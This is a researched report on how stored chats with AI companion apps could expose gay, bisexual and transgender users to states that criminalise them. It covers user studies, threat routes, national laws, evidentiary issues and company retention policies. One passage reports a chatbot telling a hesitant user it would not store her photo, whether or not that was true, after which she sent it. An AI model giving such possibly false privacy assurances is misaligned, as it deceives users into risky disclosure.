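# AI companion chat logs as an outing risk under hostile governments

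## Companion chatbots and what people tell them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that somebody uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. It may be a dedicated app, such as Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI or Nomi.AI, all named in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). It may also be a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that a user has come to treat as a confidant. People drift from practical use into companionship. Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had had a romance with an AI for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026). One had first opened ChatGPT for help with a legal case and another for workout advice.

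These conversations leave a chat log, which is the stored text, images and voice together with account details and timestamps. Many services also keep a "memory" of facts or summaries about the user, which the chatbot saves from past chats and uses in later ones. The same companion can move between emotional talk, role play and sexual content, a mix that the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* describes among young adults, so one log may hold a person's worries, fantasies and daily routine. For some gay, bisexual and transgender users, it also records a sexual orientation or gender identity they have told nobody else about.

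Outing is revealing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Anywhere, a person who is outed can lose their family or job. Under a hostile government, here meaning a state that punishes people for their orientation or identity by law or through its police, they can also be imprisoned. Some 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships, and the American advocacy group GLAAD warned in 2026 that their governments could find people through the chats AI companies hold, according to GO Magazine's *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy*.

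Most knowledge of digital outing comes from dating and messaging apps. Companion chatbots differ from these because the model ordinarily runs on a company's server, which must have the user's words in readable form to compute a reply. A messaging company has no need to read what two people write to each other, and some services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the people talking hold the keys. Encrypting the connection to a chatbot protects messages only in transit, since the company receives them in readable form. Avoiding this requires a model that runs on the user's own device or in hardware designed to lock its operator out.

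Confiding in a chatbot is safer than using a dating app in some ways. Unlike a chatbot, a match on a dating app can save screenshots, gossip, or turn out to be a police officer. A gay dating app also outs its owner to anyone who sees it on their phone, which the ChatGPT icon does not. But the chatbot user gives a company their side of a very long and candid conversation.

### How many people use them

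There is no good worldwide count of companion chatbot use, and estimates depend heavily on what counts as companionship. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports almost 500 companion apps in the app stores. Character.AI alone had around 20 million monthly users in February 2026, according to industry reports cited in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026).

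Surveys that include general assistants produce much larger numbers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. The best figure for American adults comes from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which found that 27% of those who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. That would be under 70 million people, most of whom would probably not say they have an AI companion. Neither figure shows how many users live under a hostile government.

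### Why closeted people confide in a chatbot

People commonly tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, whatever the secret. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 American users, 39% of whom had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent, quoted in the Center's *From the 2026 survey*, explained that it "feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged".

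Closeted people worry less about being judged than about the listener passing the secret on. The people best placed to help (parents, a doctor, old friends) are often the ones who must not know, and a chatbot has no link to any of them. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps and heard this reasoning repeatedly. One Replika user saw "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody", referring to the bot.

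The most direct evidence on LGBTQ+ users comes from *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey run in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and kept 73 usable responses, 60 of them from LGBTQ+ people. The survey described 15 situations in mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships, including wanting help to understand one's own gender or orientation. For each, respondents wrote whether they had turned to a chatbot, or would, and why.

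Two respondents valued the chatbot because they were not yet publicly out. One of them asked it how sexual orientation might change after transition. A gay man used Gemini to think through whether he could be happy with a family. A lesbian who was considering whether she was non-binary lived in a rural, religious area and preferred an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to anyone she might meet there. Others had nobody to ask or could not afford a therapist.

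Four other respondents were reluctant to mention their LGBTQ+ identity to a chatbot at all. One man, otherwise positive about the technology, feared that it might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" himself, but still wrote, "i try not to leave a record". The paper also includes him among those who praised chatbots for their privacy, and another respondent praised their anonymity while voicing general privacy concerns. These views are compatible because a chatbot can be private from a user's family but not from the company that runs it or a government that can get that company's data.

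Hobbs and colleagues point out that the people who most value a chatbot as a refuge, those who are not out, also have the most to lose from a breach. But averaged over the 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used one. The researchers' model gives a 95% probability that the true gap is between 18.6 points less likely and half a point more likely, so the overall difference is likely but not certain. Among the individual situations, the 95% range excludes zero only for relationship advice. Only a third of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, against 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents.

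The survey can't support much more than that. The comparison group is 13 people. All respondents wrote in English, most were under 35, and their habits were self-reported, not observed. The largest gap for this report is geographical. Of the 73, 56 lived in the United States, South Africa, the United Kingdom, Brazil or Portugal, none of which outlaws same-sex relations, and the researchers did not set out to sample countries that do. People in those countries may confide more in chatbots because they have fewer alternatives, or less because they have more to fear, and the survey gives reasons to expect either.

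### Whom users worry about

Studies of companion users in general suggest that many people focus on the wrong danger. Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people, and the most common fear, raised by 11, was that others would see their conversations, especially friends, relatives or colleagues. Seven worried about what the platform did with their data. The sample is too small to measure how common each fear is, but the order makes sense, since a user can picture a mother reading the chat far more easily than an engineer or a prosecutor.

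One of the eleven interviewees, a Dutch user of Nomi.AI, raised outing directly. He told the interviewers that some people discover through the app that they are gay, and asked what would happen if that got out and their parents or wife learned of it. He was worried about a hypothetical leak to family and did not mention the state.

Chiu and Foote's interviewees, by contrast, had little fear of other people because the bot could not gossip, and one was more concerned about the company behind it than about the technology. The two results can be reconciled because Ma and colleagues' participants were thinking of who would end up reading the chat, while Chiu and Foote's were thinking of whom they were giving it to. In both groups, concern about the company existed alongside considerable trust or resignation. A Nomi.AI user trusted the firm partly because it had "insisted that it's encrypted",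 but encryption does not protect chats from a court order if the firm holds the keys.

People tend to become less cautious with companion chatbots over time. All 17 participants in Ma and colleagues' study said they shared more as their attachment deepened, and 13 had disclosed personal details, including sexual experiences, photographs, political opinions and where they lived. The chatbot's replies can speed this up. When one woman hesitated to send a photo because of privacy concerns, her chatbot replied that it would not store the photo, and she sent it. A language model can generate such an assurance whether or not the company's servers store the photo.

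Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, analysed 111 posts, with more than 4,400 comments, from a Reddit forum for Replika users. People there had told their chatbots about their sexual preferences, their mental health and the details of their days, and hardly any of them discussed privacy. Azam and colleagues collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit forums and found many worries about privacy. They had searched for terms like "privacy" and "delete data", so their collection shows what worried users are concerned about, but not how common such worries are. Those users had come to see their chats as something like a diary. They wanted to know which employees could read them, and doubted that deleting a chat really removed it.

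They also objected when apps asked for identity documents or a selfie to check their age. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees protected themselves with false names and spare email addresses, and one reasoned that plain text could not be traced back to its writer. But a false name no longer hides a user who has shown the app a passport. Even without a passport, the log comes with metadata, which is data about a chat other than its content, such as the account, the time, the device, the network address and the size of each message.

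Users in this research only occasionally mention governments. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study, who lived in China, feared being reported for political remarks to her chatbot. Some Replika users held back in sexual role play because they thought the authorities might use it against them, and one worried that new laws could be introduced at any time.

### The threat model

A threat model lists what needs protecting, who wants it, how they could get it and what harm follows. Here, the link between a trait and an identifiable person needs protecting. The users above tend to guard it either by hiding who they are and talking freely, or by using their real account and leaving the trait out. Identity checks and metadata weaken the first approach, and the second fails if somebody can work out the trait from the remaining data.

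Copies of a chat log may exist on the user's phone, in the phone's backups, on the app company's servers, and with any supplier behind the app. Many companion products are wrapper apps, which send the user's messages to another company's model and often keep their own copy, so two companies in two countries can hold the same disclosure.

People who might want a copy of someone's chat logs differ in how they can get one and how much proof they need. A relative can pick up an unlocked phone, while police can often do that and also serve a warrant. Prosecutors need evidence that a court will accept, but an intelligence service may be content with a name to watch. A blackmailer needs only a victim who believes that exposure would be ruinous, and a hostile government's laws give victims reason to believe it. The state can arrest and prosecute people, families can attack them or throw them out,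 criminals can extort them, and employers can dismiss them. All of these harms except prosecution can result from a guess that would never hold up in court.

There are four ways, called routes from here on, in which a log can expose its user.

| Route | Who might use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Phone search | Police, relatives | The phone, unlocked, with chats saved or the account signed in |
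| Legal compulsion: a warrant, subpoena, treaty request or licence condition that makes a company hand over data | Police, prosecutors, intelligence services | A company that has the log and that the state can put pressure on |
| Leak or sale | Thieves, blackmailers, data buyers, governments among them | A company that secures the log badly or trades in it |
| Inference: working out the trait from signs | Anyone holding some of the user's text or watching the connection | Text that hints at the trait, or revealing metadata |

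The routes by which a government obtains chat logs can combine. Thieves may sell it a stolen database, and an officer who finds a companion app on someone's phone may then order the app's maker to hand over the rest of the logs. The evidence for these routes is uneven. Much of it comes from dating and messaging apps, and some comes only from research.

The table omits retention, the keeping of data after a conversation ends, because storage alone outs nobody. Someone still has to obtain the data through a search, an order, theft or purchase. But most of what the table lists requires stored data. A company that has truly deleted a log cannot surrender or lose it, and a phone with no saved chats and no signed-in account gives a searching officer little to read. Retention also determines how far back an adversary can look. The Replika user's unease about future laws was therefore well founded,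 since a conversation that was harmless when it took place can become evidence if the law changes while the company still has it.

Inference about a user's sexual orientation or gender identity often starts from a stored chat log, where the user never states either but leaves enough hints for a person or program to guess. It can also start from the encrypted traffic between phone and server, because the timing and size of messages may reveal the subject of a chat. Anyone who records that traffic has their own copy, which neither the user nor the company can delete.

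## What the laws punish and what courts accept as proof

The harm a chat log can do to its writer depends first on what the local law punishes. Some laws punish sexual acts, which a conversation with a machine can hardly prove. Others punish speech, associations or offences against public morals, and under those laws the conversation may be most of the evidence.

### How many states

Homosexuality is illegal in 65 countries, according to the latest count. Stewart (2026) published it on 18 November in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* on Erasing 76 Crimes, a news site that tracks these laws. ILGA World, a federation of more than 2,300 LGBTI organisations, keeps its own database. Its *Pride Month* (2026) also gives 65, but the two lists of countries differ slightly.

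ILGA World counts only UN member states, and it published its figure in June, before Trinidad and Tobago's law fell on 10 November. Erasing 76 Crimes includes Gaza and has since dropped Trinidad and Tobago. In June, according to its *List of 66 countries where homosexuality is illegal* (2026), Gaza was the only place on its list that ILGA World left out. Removing Trinidad and Tobago from both lists leaves 64 UN member states in December 2026, plus Gaza. This count is uncertain because ILGA World's review of the year does not mention Niger, whose new law reached the news only in June. If ILGA World had not yet counted Niger, adding Niger would keep its total at 65.

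Any such total also depends on what counts as a law. ILGA World's figure includes two states that in practice prosecute people under other laws. Lebanon remains on the Erasing 76 Crimes list although courts there have twice ruled against using the country's law on same-sex intimacy. Indonesia is on the list because of laws in two provinces and four cities.

A count of bans on same-sex acts misses some hostile governments. It leaves out Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which have no such ban but do ban "propaganda" about homosexuality. It also leaves out Turkey, though Stewart's *Turkey* (2026) reported in September that raids there had targeted 162 people and that the government was blocking LGBTQ+ websites and social media accounts.

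Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, and in five more the law is unclear, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* (2026), which draws on ILGA World's data. An earlier ILGA World report, summarised in MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*, named the seven as Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Nigeria (in 12 of its states), Saudi Arabia, Uganda and Yemen. It listed the unclear cases as Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates.

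### What has changed since 2024

The number of criminalising countries fell for most of this century, from 92 in ILGA's first count in 2006 to a low of 63 on Stewart's list. New laws in West Africa then reversed the trend. Mali passed one in 2024 and Burkina Faso in 2025 (GCN, *Niger criminalises LGBTQ+ activity under repressive new penal code*, 2026). Burkina Faso's maximum sentence is five years in prison (Colvin, *Anti-LGBTI laws tightened in Niger*, 2026).

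Niger went further with a new penal code that sets five to ten years in prison for anyone who "commits or attempts to commit an immodest or unnatural act", or who practises "LGBTQIA+ acts", as quoted in *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (Associated Press, 2026). According to *Niger's New Anti-LGBTQIA+ Law Violates the Human Rights of Intersex Persons* (Dalal, 2026), Article 390 sets the same sentence for people who "artificially change their sex at birth", Article 391 sets ten to twenty years for those who enter a same-sex marriage and for the organisers, officiants and witnesses, and Article 392 punishes forming an LGBTQIA+ association.

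Niger's law criminalising same-sex intimacy took effect on 11 June 2026, an adviser to the country's justice minister told the Associated Press. But Human Dignity Trust's *Niger criminalises same-sex intimacy for the first time in its history* (2026) gives February as the probable date of enactment and reports that news outlets missed it until June. The charity had not yet been able to obtain the text. People in Niger may have kept chatting with AI companions for months without knowing that the law had changed.

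On 11 March 2026 Senegal's National Assembly voted to raise the sentence for "unnatural acts" from 1–5 years in prison to 5–10. As the prime minister described the bill in DW's *Senegal PM proposes doubling jail terms for same-sex acts* (2026), the offence covers sex between men or between women and any other act "of a sexual nature". The law also creates a new offence of promoting "homosexuality, bisexuality, transsexuality". FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, criticises this offence in *Senegal* (2026) as vague enough to reach lawyers and journalists, and urges the president not to sign the bill. By June ILGA World was describing a wave of arrests under the tightened provisions.

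Trinidad and Tobago's High Court struck down the country's ban on sex between men in 2018, in a case brought by a gay man, Jason Jones. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and restored the penalties of a 1925 act. Human Dignity Trust's *Jason Jones v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* lists these as five years for buggery and two for gross indecency between men. Jones then appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which is still the country's highest court.

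The appeal depended on a "savings clause", a constitutional provision that protects laws inherited from the colonial period from human rights challenges. Trinidad and Tobago's government argued that its 1986 Sexual Offences Act merely carried the old offences forward. The Privy Council held that the 1986 sections were new laws and so were not protected, according to Outright International's *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago’s Same-Sex Criminalization Laws* (2026). It then found that they violated the right to private and family life. ABC News' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous and cannot be appealed. Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica and St Vincent and the Grenadines keep similar laws.

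The two reversals also changed what an old chat could be used to prove. A Trinidadian who told a chatbot about his boyfriend in 2024 was describing lawful conduct. From March 2025 that conduct was punishable by up to five years in prison, and 20 months later it was lawful again. The authorities had not enforced the law in recent history, so its return may have sent nobody to prison. In Senegal, a stored chat now carries far more risk than it did in February.

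### Five kinds of offence

Laws used against gay, bisexual and transgender people ask prosecutors to prove quite different things.

| Kind of offence | Where | What the prosecution has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual act | Senegal, Niger and most other criminalising states | That an act took place or, in Niger, that somebody attempted one |
| Indecency or "debauchery" | Egypt; Niger before its new code | Conduct that a court finds indecent, sometimes with proof that it was public or habitual |
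| "Promotion" or "propaganda" | Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Senegal | Favourable expression, normally addressed to other people |
| Cybercrime against "family values" | Egypt | Use of technology in a way that offends those values |
| "Extremism" | Russia | Participation in a banned "movement" |

Suppose that a user writes to a companion chatbot, "I think I am in love with a man at work."

This invented message is compromising only if the police believe a man wrote it, since a woman could send it without risk from any country on the list. An investigator therefore also needs something in the account that identifies the sender, such as a name, phone number, photograph or identity document. If a transgender woman sent the message as a straight woman, a court that went by the sex on her papers would still read it as a man's confession.

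The message is poor evidence under a law against sexual acts. The Trinidadian offences that Jones challenged are typical. According to the court's page for the Privy Council case *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026), section 13 of the act prohibited "buggery" and section 16 prohibited other "sex acts", with an exception for a consenting man and woman in private. Both offences require a physical act, but the message records a hesitant feeling that the other man may know nothing about. Falling in love is also not an attempt to commit an act in the ordinary sense of "attempt", although Niger's courts have yet to show how they will interpret the word in their own law. The message does give police a lead. "A man at work" narrows the search to a few colleagues, and the police can question one of them even if he has never used a chatbot.

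Indecency laws are looser. Egypt prosecutes men for "debauchery" under a 1961 law on prostitution, which in principle requires habitual conduct. One sentence about one colleague shows no habit, but somebody who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year may have mentioned partners, meetings and places, all with timestamps, and a prosecutor could use that sequence to argue habit. Niger's history suggests that police don't always need the wording of a law to fit. Its previous code had no offence covering same-sex relations between adults, yet Dalal describes law enforcement agencies locking people up under its articles on public indecency and indecent assault.

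The promotion offences are the hardest to apply to a private message to a chatbot, because promotion needs an audience. Russia's law, which Parliament extended in 2022, prohibits positive mention of same-sex love in traditional media, social media, advertising and film, and a closed chat is none of these. The user would come closer to the offence by posting a screenshot of the conversation or publishing a post the chatbot drafted.

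Under laws against promoting homosexuality, the chatbot's reply may fit the offence better than the user's message. If the reply is that there is nothing wrong with a man loving another man, a company has made a favourable statement about homosexuality to a member of the public. Promotion laws therefore give a government a reason to act against the app. Malaysia has already blocked the websites of several dating apps linked to the LGBTI community, and a companion app with a sympathetic tone could be next. By ILGA World's count, at least 63 countries have laws that limit expression about LGBTI subjects, nearly as many as ban same-sex acts.

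Egypt's cybercrime law could make a chat log the offence itself, rather than evidence of a sexual act. Defence lawyers there report that prosecutors increasingly add cybercrime charges to the older morality charges, and that the cases then go to economic courts, which have lower standards of evidence and higher penalties. The law punishes infringing "any family principles or values in Egyptian society" and does not require a sexual act, so a court could decide that a message a man typed into an online service is an offence. That would stretch existing practice, because the prosecutions that lawyers describe rest on dating apps, message threads and social media posts, where another person received the words. The law's vague wording leaves the judge to decide whether confiding in software infringes family values.

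Extremism charges depend on association. In 2023 Russia designated the "international LGBT movement" an extremist organisation, and ILGA World reports dozens of raids on clubs and charges against members of the community since then. No organisation of that name exists, so there is no membership list, and investigators have to infer participation from what people do, own or say. Being in love with a colleague isn't participation, but a log that also mentioned a night at a raided club, a donation to an LGBTQ+ group or help with an event would be much more dangerous. People mention such things to a companion because they are part of their week.

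In September 2025 Russia also began fining people a few thousand roubles for deliberately searching online for extremist material and gaining access to it. It is unsettled whether a chatbot query counts as a search. Asking an assistant that searches the web to find a banned text would seem to be covered, since the assistant is working as a search engine. A companion app that only generates conversation doesn't look anything up, and the invented message doesn't ask it to. But people often follow a confession with a question, and "are there groups for men like me?" is riskier under this law than the sentence about the man at work.

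### What weak evidence is good for

In a fair trial, the message would not prove most of these offences. Much of the harm comes before trial, when officials can act on less than proof.

Police can arrest someone on suspicion alone, and sometimes without a valid law. The US Supreme Court ruled laws against sodomy unconstitutional in 2003, but Erasing 76 Crimes counts 12 states that still have them on the books. Police in those states have arrested dozens of LGBT people under these laws in the recent past. They went free because prosecutors would not bring cases they were bound to lose. Where such a law is valid, prosecutors don't have that reason to drop a case. Even someone released after a night in a cell may already have been outed to family, neighbours and employer.

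A private chat may matter most during interrogation. A suspect who might deny a rumour will find it harder to deny his own words, read back to him with the date and time. An officer can then bluff that a colleague has already talked, or offer to keep the matter from the man's parents if he signs a confession. If he confesses to an act, the prosecution has the proof that the chat lacked, and the log need never appear in court. Court files would then understate how often chat logs mattered, because they would record the confession but not what prompted it.

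The log can also support a charge that is more about who someone is than what he did. Niger's code, for example, punishes "practising" acts that it calls lesbian, gay, transgender, queer, intersex and asexual. Nobody can say what an asexual act would be, so the phrase makes sense only as a description of a kind of person, and a declaration of love for a man is close to direct evidence of being one. Courts elsewhere reach a similar result under narrower laws by treating signs of orientation as evidence of conduct. Defence lawyers in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia described cases including one in which the prosecutor used a text message reading "I like you". The invented message is more explicit, but it was sent to a chatbot rather than a person.

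### Role play and fiction

A companion log is unreliable evidence for reasons that do not apply to ordinary messages. When a man texts another man "I miss you", a court can usually assume that he is writing as himself to a real person. On a companion app he may be playing a character, who may differ from him in sex, age and history. The line "I think I am in love with a man at work" could come from a male user playing a woman, a novelist trying out dialogue, or a straight man curious how the chatbot will answer, and the words in the log would be the same in each case.

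Users rarely mark where they switch between real life and fiction. A conversation can begin with a real complaint about a manager, turn into an office romance with invented people, and return to the real manager the next morning. The user knows which parts are fiction, but someone reading the transcript may not be able to tell.

The chatbot also writes half of the conversation and can steer the rest, by introducing a sexual theme that the user merely goes along with or by suggesting a label for his feelings. An investigator who is careless or has an arrest quota may attribute all of it to the account holder. The app's memory makes this worse. If it condenses a long exchange into a stored fact such as "the user is in love with a male colleague", it drops the user's "I think" and any sign that the exchange was a story. To an investigator who finds the memory first, it looks like a factual record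 about the user.

A defence lawyer can make all of these points, and they are strong against a charge that requires an act. They help far less where the law punishes expression. ILGA World reports that over the past year China has enforced its obscenity laws against writers of gay erotica. It was no defence that their work was fiction. A man who tells an Egyptian economic court that he was only role-playing a love affair with another man may avoid the inference that he is gay while admitting to the conduct that the court finds offensive. The argument also does little at the police station or in the family home, where nobody has to consider it.

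### Gender identity, religion, HIV and abortion

The same test applies to other traits that states punish, and for several of them a chat log is stronger proof than it is for same-sex acts.

Gender identity is the clearest case. Niger's code applies to anyone who "artificially changes or attempts to change their birth sex", as worded in MambaOnline's *Niger Becomes Latest African Country to Criminalise LGBTQ+ People*. People who are transitioning ask for advice over time about hormones, doses, side effects and blood tests. A log of those questions shows dated steps towards what the law prohibits, and an "attempt" is enough to break it. Turkey's government has reportedly worked on a law against any "conduct contrary to the biological sex", a phrase loose enough to cover clothing or a change of name, which a user might well discuss with a companion first.

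Some states punish leaving the majority religion or insulting it. A user who writes "I no longer believe in God" may have admitted everything that a charge of apostasy alleges, whereas prosecutors who use a confession of love to prove a sexual act still have to infer that the act took place. Blasphemy is an offence of expression, so the main doubt is whether a remark that only a machine received counts as expression. The answer may depend on whether the statute requires a public audience. Role play complicates these cases as well, since a user can write an unbeliever's part without being one.

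Where the law punishes exposing a partner to HIV, prosecutors commonly have to show that the accused knew he was infected, and a dated question to a chatbot about a positive test is better proof of that than most evidence. An HIV diagnosis can also lead police to suspect homosexuality. Human Rights Watch warned in February that the arrests in Senegal had raised concern for the safety of people living with HIV, DW reported. Someone with HIV who mentions his medication to a chatbot, but never his orientation, might still give an investigator a reason to look further.

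Abortion is an act, like sex, but planning one leaves much more specific evidence than a feeling does. A question about where to get pills, how many weeks is too late or what to do about bleeding at home can show a pregnancy, an intention and a date.

### Hostile authorities inside democracies

Abortion also shows that the hostile authority need not be a national government. Since the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, each state has made its own rules, and twelve had banned it outright at the time of the interviews discussed below. Five of those states (Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Texas) are also among the 12 that Erasing 76 Crimes lists as still having unenforceable sodomy laws. Those laws could be enforced again if the Supreme Court reversed its ruling against them, and one justice has recently suggested that it should reconsider. Indonesia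 has no nationwide ban on same-sex acts, but Aceh and South Sumatra do, so an act that is legal in one part of the country can be a crime in another.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave under such an authority and is the closest available study to the problem of the companion log. The researchers interviewed 18 American adults for 60 to 90 minutes each. The participants were 14 women and four non-binary people, all assigned female at birth, who had asked general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about sexual and reproductive health. Nine lived in states that ban abortion and nine in states where it is legal.

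Participants named the government as a danger far more readily than the companion users in the previous section did. They worried that authorities could subpoena the company or watch conversations, or that the chatbot might flag a sensitive question, and that criminal charges could follow. Participants in states with abortion bans were more often afraid to ask about abortion. Those elsewhere felt safer, partly because they trusted the companies more and partly because they did not see themselves as likely targets. Most participants were comfortable discussing other topics, with exceptions including sexually transmitted infections and, for some, sexual orientation and gender identity.

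Few participants did more to protect themselves than hold back details or delete data, even if they were cautious about a subject. Some believed that closing the browser, or asking the chatbot to forget, would delete their data. Only two, both with technical backgrounds, thought any topic was too sensitive to raise. One woman in Indiana, where abortion is banned, had asked a chatbot about access to abortion clinics and rated her privacy concern as one out of ten. A non-binary participant in New York had used ChatGPT to interpret hormone test results and asked it about gender-affirming treatment. That was lawful in New York, but in Niger the same chat would come close to documenting an offence.

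The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many reason that way. The researchers balanced participants with high and low concern about privacy, so the average scores, 4.0 in the states with bans and 5.9 in the others, do not contradict the finding about fear of abortion questions. They changed their questions after the first three interviews, and two of those three participants never discussed abortion. They also interviewed only people who had used a chatbot for these purposes, which leaves out anyone too frightened to start. That missing group could be large among closeted people under a hostile government, and nobody has interviewed them in the same way.

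## Where a companion chat is stored and for how long

Suppose the man who wrote "I think I am in love with a man at work" is called Moussa and lives in Dakar, where sex between men now carries five to ten years in prison. He types the sentence into a companion app run from California, which answers within seconds. By then, his words may already be on the machines of three companies.

Moussa and his app are fictional, but the practices below are real. Many come from the version of Replika's *Privacy Policy* that was online in November 2026. In it, Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, explains in unusual detail who receives which data. A privacy policy records what a company promises, and outsiders can rarely check the company's servers to see whether it keeps those promises.

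### The copies one message leaves

| Copy | Who holds it | What it contains | What deleting the chat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone storage and notifications | Moussa, and anyone with his unlocked phone | Saved messages, previews of replies | Usually clears the app, but not always the notifications |
| Phone backup | Google, Apple or his own computer | Whatever files the app's developer lets the phone back up | Nothing, until a newer backup replaces the old one |
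| App database | The companion company and its cloud host | The whole conversation, with account, device, time and rough location | Starts a clock, commonly 30 to 60 days |
| Model supplier | The company whose model writes the reply | The message and enough earlier chat to make sense of it | Nothing directly; a contract between the two companies sets the period |
| Saved memory | The companion company | Short statements about Moussa | Often nothing; he has to delete the memory too |
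| Safety filters and reviewers | The companion company and its contractors | Flagged messages and their context | May not reach them, if the company keeps them for safety reasons |
| Analytics and advertising | Outside firms | Installs, purchases and device identifiers, normally without chat text | Nothing |
| Server backups | The companion company and its cloud host | The database as it stood on an earlier date | Nothing, until the backup expires |

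Moussa has the most control over the copy on his phone. Some apps save the conversation there and others fetch it from the server each time, but a signed-in app shows the history either way. Notifications are easier to overlook. A companion tends to bring up things its user has confided, so the preview on his lock screen may read "Did you talk to him today?"

The company links each message to the user's account. Replika collects the user's name, email address, birth date, device type and ID, IP address, and the city or region inferred from that address. It also asks for pronouns, and its website sign-up asks for gender, so a transgender user's identity can be on record before their first conversation. Under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in the version that covers Senegal, the company collects ChatGPT users' IP addresses, the date and time of each request, and the name and general location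 of the device.

If Moussa's app is a wrapper app, it sends his words to another company. Replika uses outside suppliers for text, images and voice. It says it removes identifying details first and that its contracts forbid suppliers to train on the data. Suppliers may keep a conversation only as long as it takes to produce the reply, unless they need it longer for "service integrity, security, or legal compliance". Even without Moussa's name and email address, the text sent would still contain his confession, and it may also name the ministry he works for if he has mentioned it.

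How long a supplier keeps messages depends on its contract with the app maker. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes such traffic from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs the messages. Moussa cannot see which arrangement his app has. He has no account with the supplier, so he has no delete button there either.

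Advertising firms may learn that Moussa uses the app, though they don't receive his messages. Replika sends Meta, Google and a measurement company called AppsFlyer details of installs, sign-ups and purchases. Outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Brazil and Switzerland, it also sends a hashed email address, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same address. Meta can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match, which Replika says is the purpose. Meta could then connect Moussa's Facebook account to an AI companion subscription. Replika asks for consent first wherever the law requires it, but names no African country among those places.

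### How three services compare

Replika publishes its own retention rules, and OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Character.AI details below come from Terms.Law's (2026) automated assessment of the policy in force since 1 July and from DeleteMe's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*, so they are less certain than the other two columns.

| | Replika | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
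|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Text for 24 months; photos, video and voice for 12; memories and diary as long as the account exists | As long as the company finds necessary, with no fixed period | Until the user deletes the chat; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Training | Small, anonymised portions, for Replika's own systems | Yes; opt-out in the European Economic Area and the UK | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
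| Human review | "Where necessary", for signs of serious harm | Outside vendors moderate content | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and training |
| Sharing | Model suppliers and hosts; activity data, but no chats, to advertising firms | Vendors, plus advertising and analytics firms for tailored advertising | Service providers; no chats to advertisers |
| Deletion | Within 60 days of closing the account | On request, with rights that depend on where the user lives | Within 30 days, with exceptions |

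The best service for Moussa depends on his habits. If he forgets about the conversation, Replika is better because it should delete the text after two years, while ChatGPT would keep it indefinitely. If he regrets the message the next morning, he can delete that one chat from ChatGPT, and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days. A file he uploaded may still survive, because ChatGPT can save files separately from the chat.

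Replika may also delete a dormant account after 12 months, but only if its owner never bought anything. A single purchase keeps the account open, along with its memories and diary.

OpenAI keeps chats past its 30-day limit if it must do so for security or legal reasons, or if it has already "de-identified and disassociated" them from the account. It can use the de-identified chats for training, and nobody can remove their influence from a finished model. For Moussa, that is a smaller danger than the log, which is attached to his account. OpenAI tells users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anybody to review.

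*User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined six large developers' policies and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept them indefinitely. Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The oldest were almost three years old by then.

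Character.AI users can build characters and publish them for others to talk to. Unusually, the company reserves the right to keep a published character active after its creator deletes the account. If Moussa modelled a character on his colleague and made it public, he might not be able to withdraw it.

In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and gave every one its warning label. Only one met its minimum security standards. Ten either shared or sold personal data or gave too little information to rule it out, and about half did not promise all users the right to delete their data. CrushOn.AI's policy listed "gender-affirming care information" among the things it might collect.

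Mozilla also counted an average of 2,663 trackers a minute across 11 apps, but one app had 24,354 and the other ten averaged about 500. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* criticizes the app for accepting the password "11111111".

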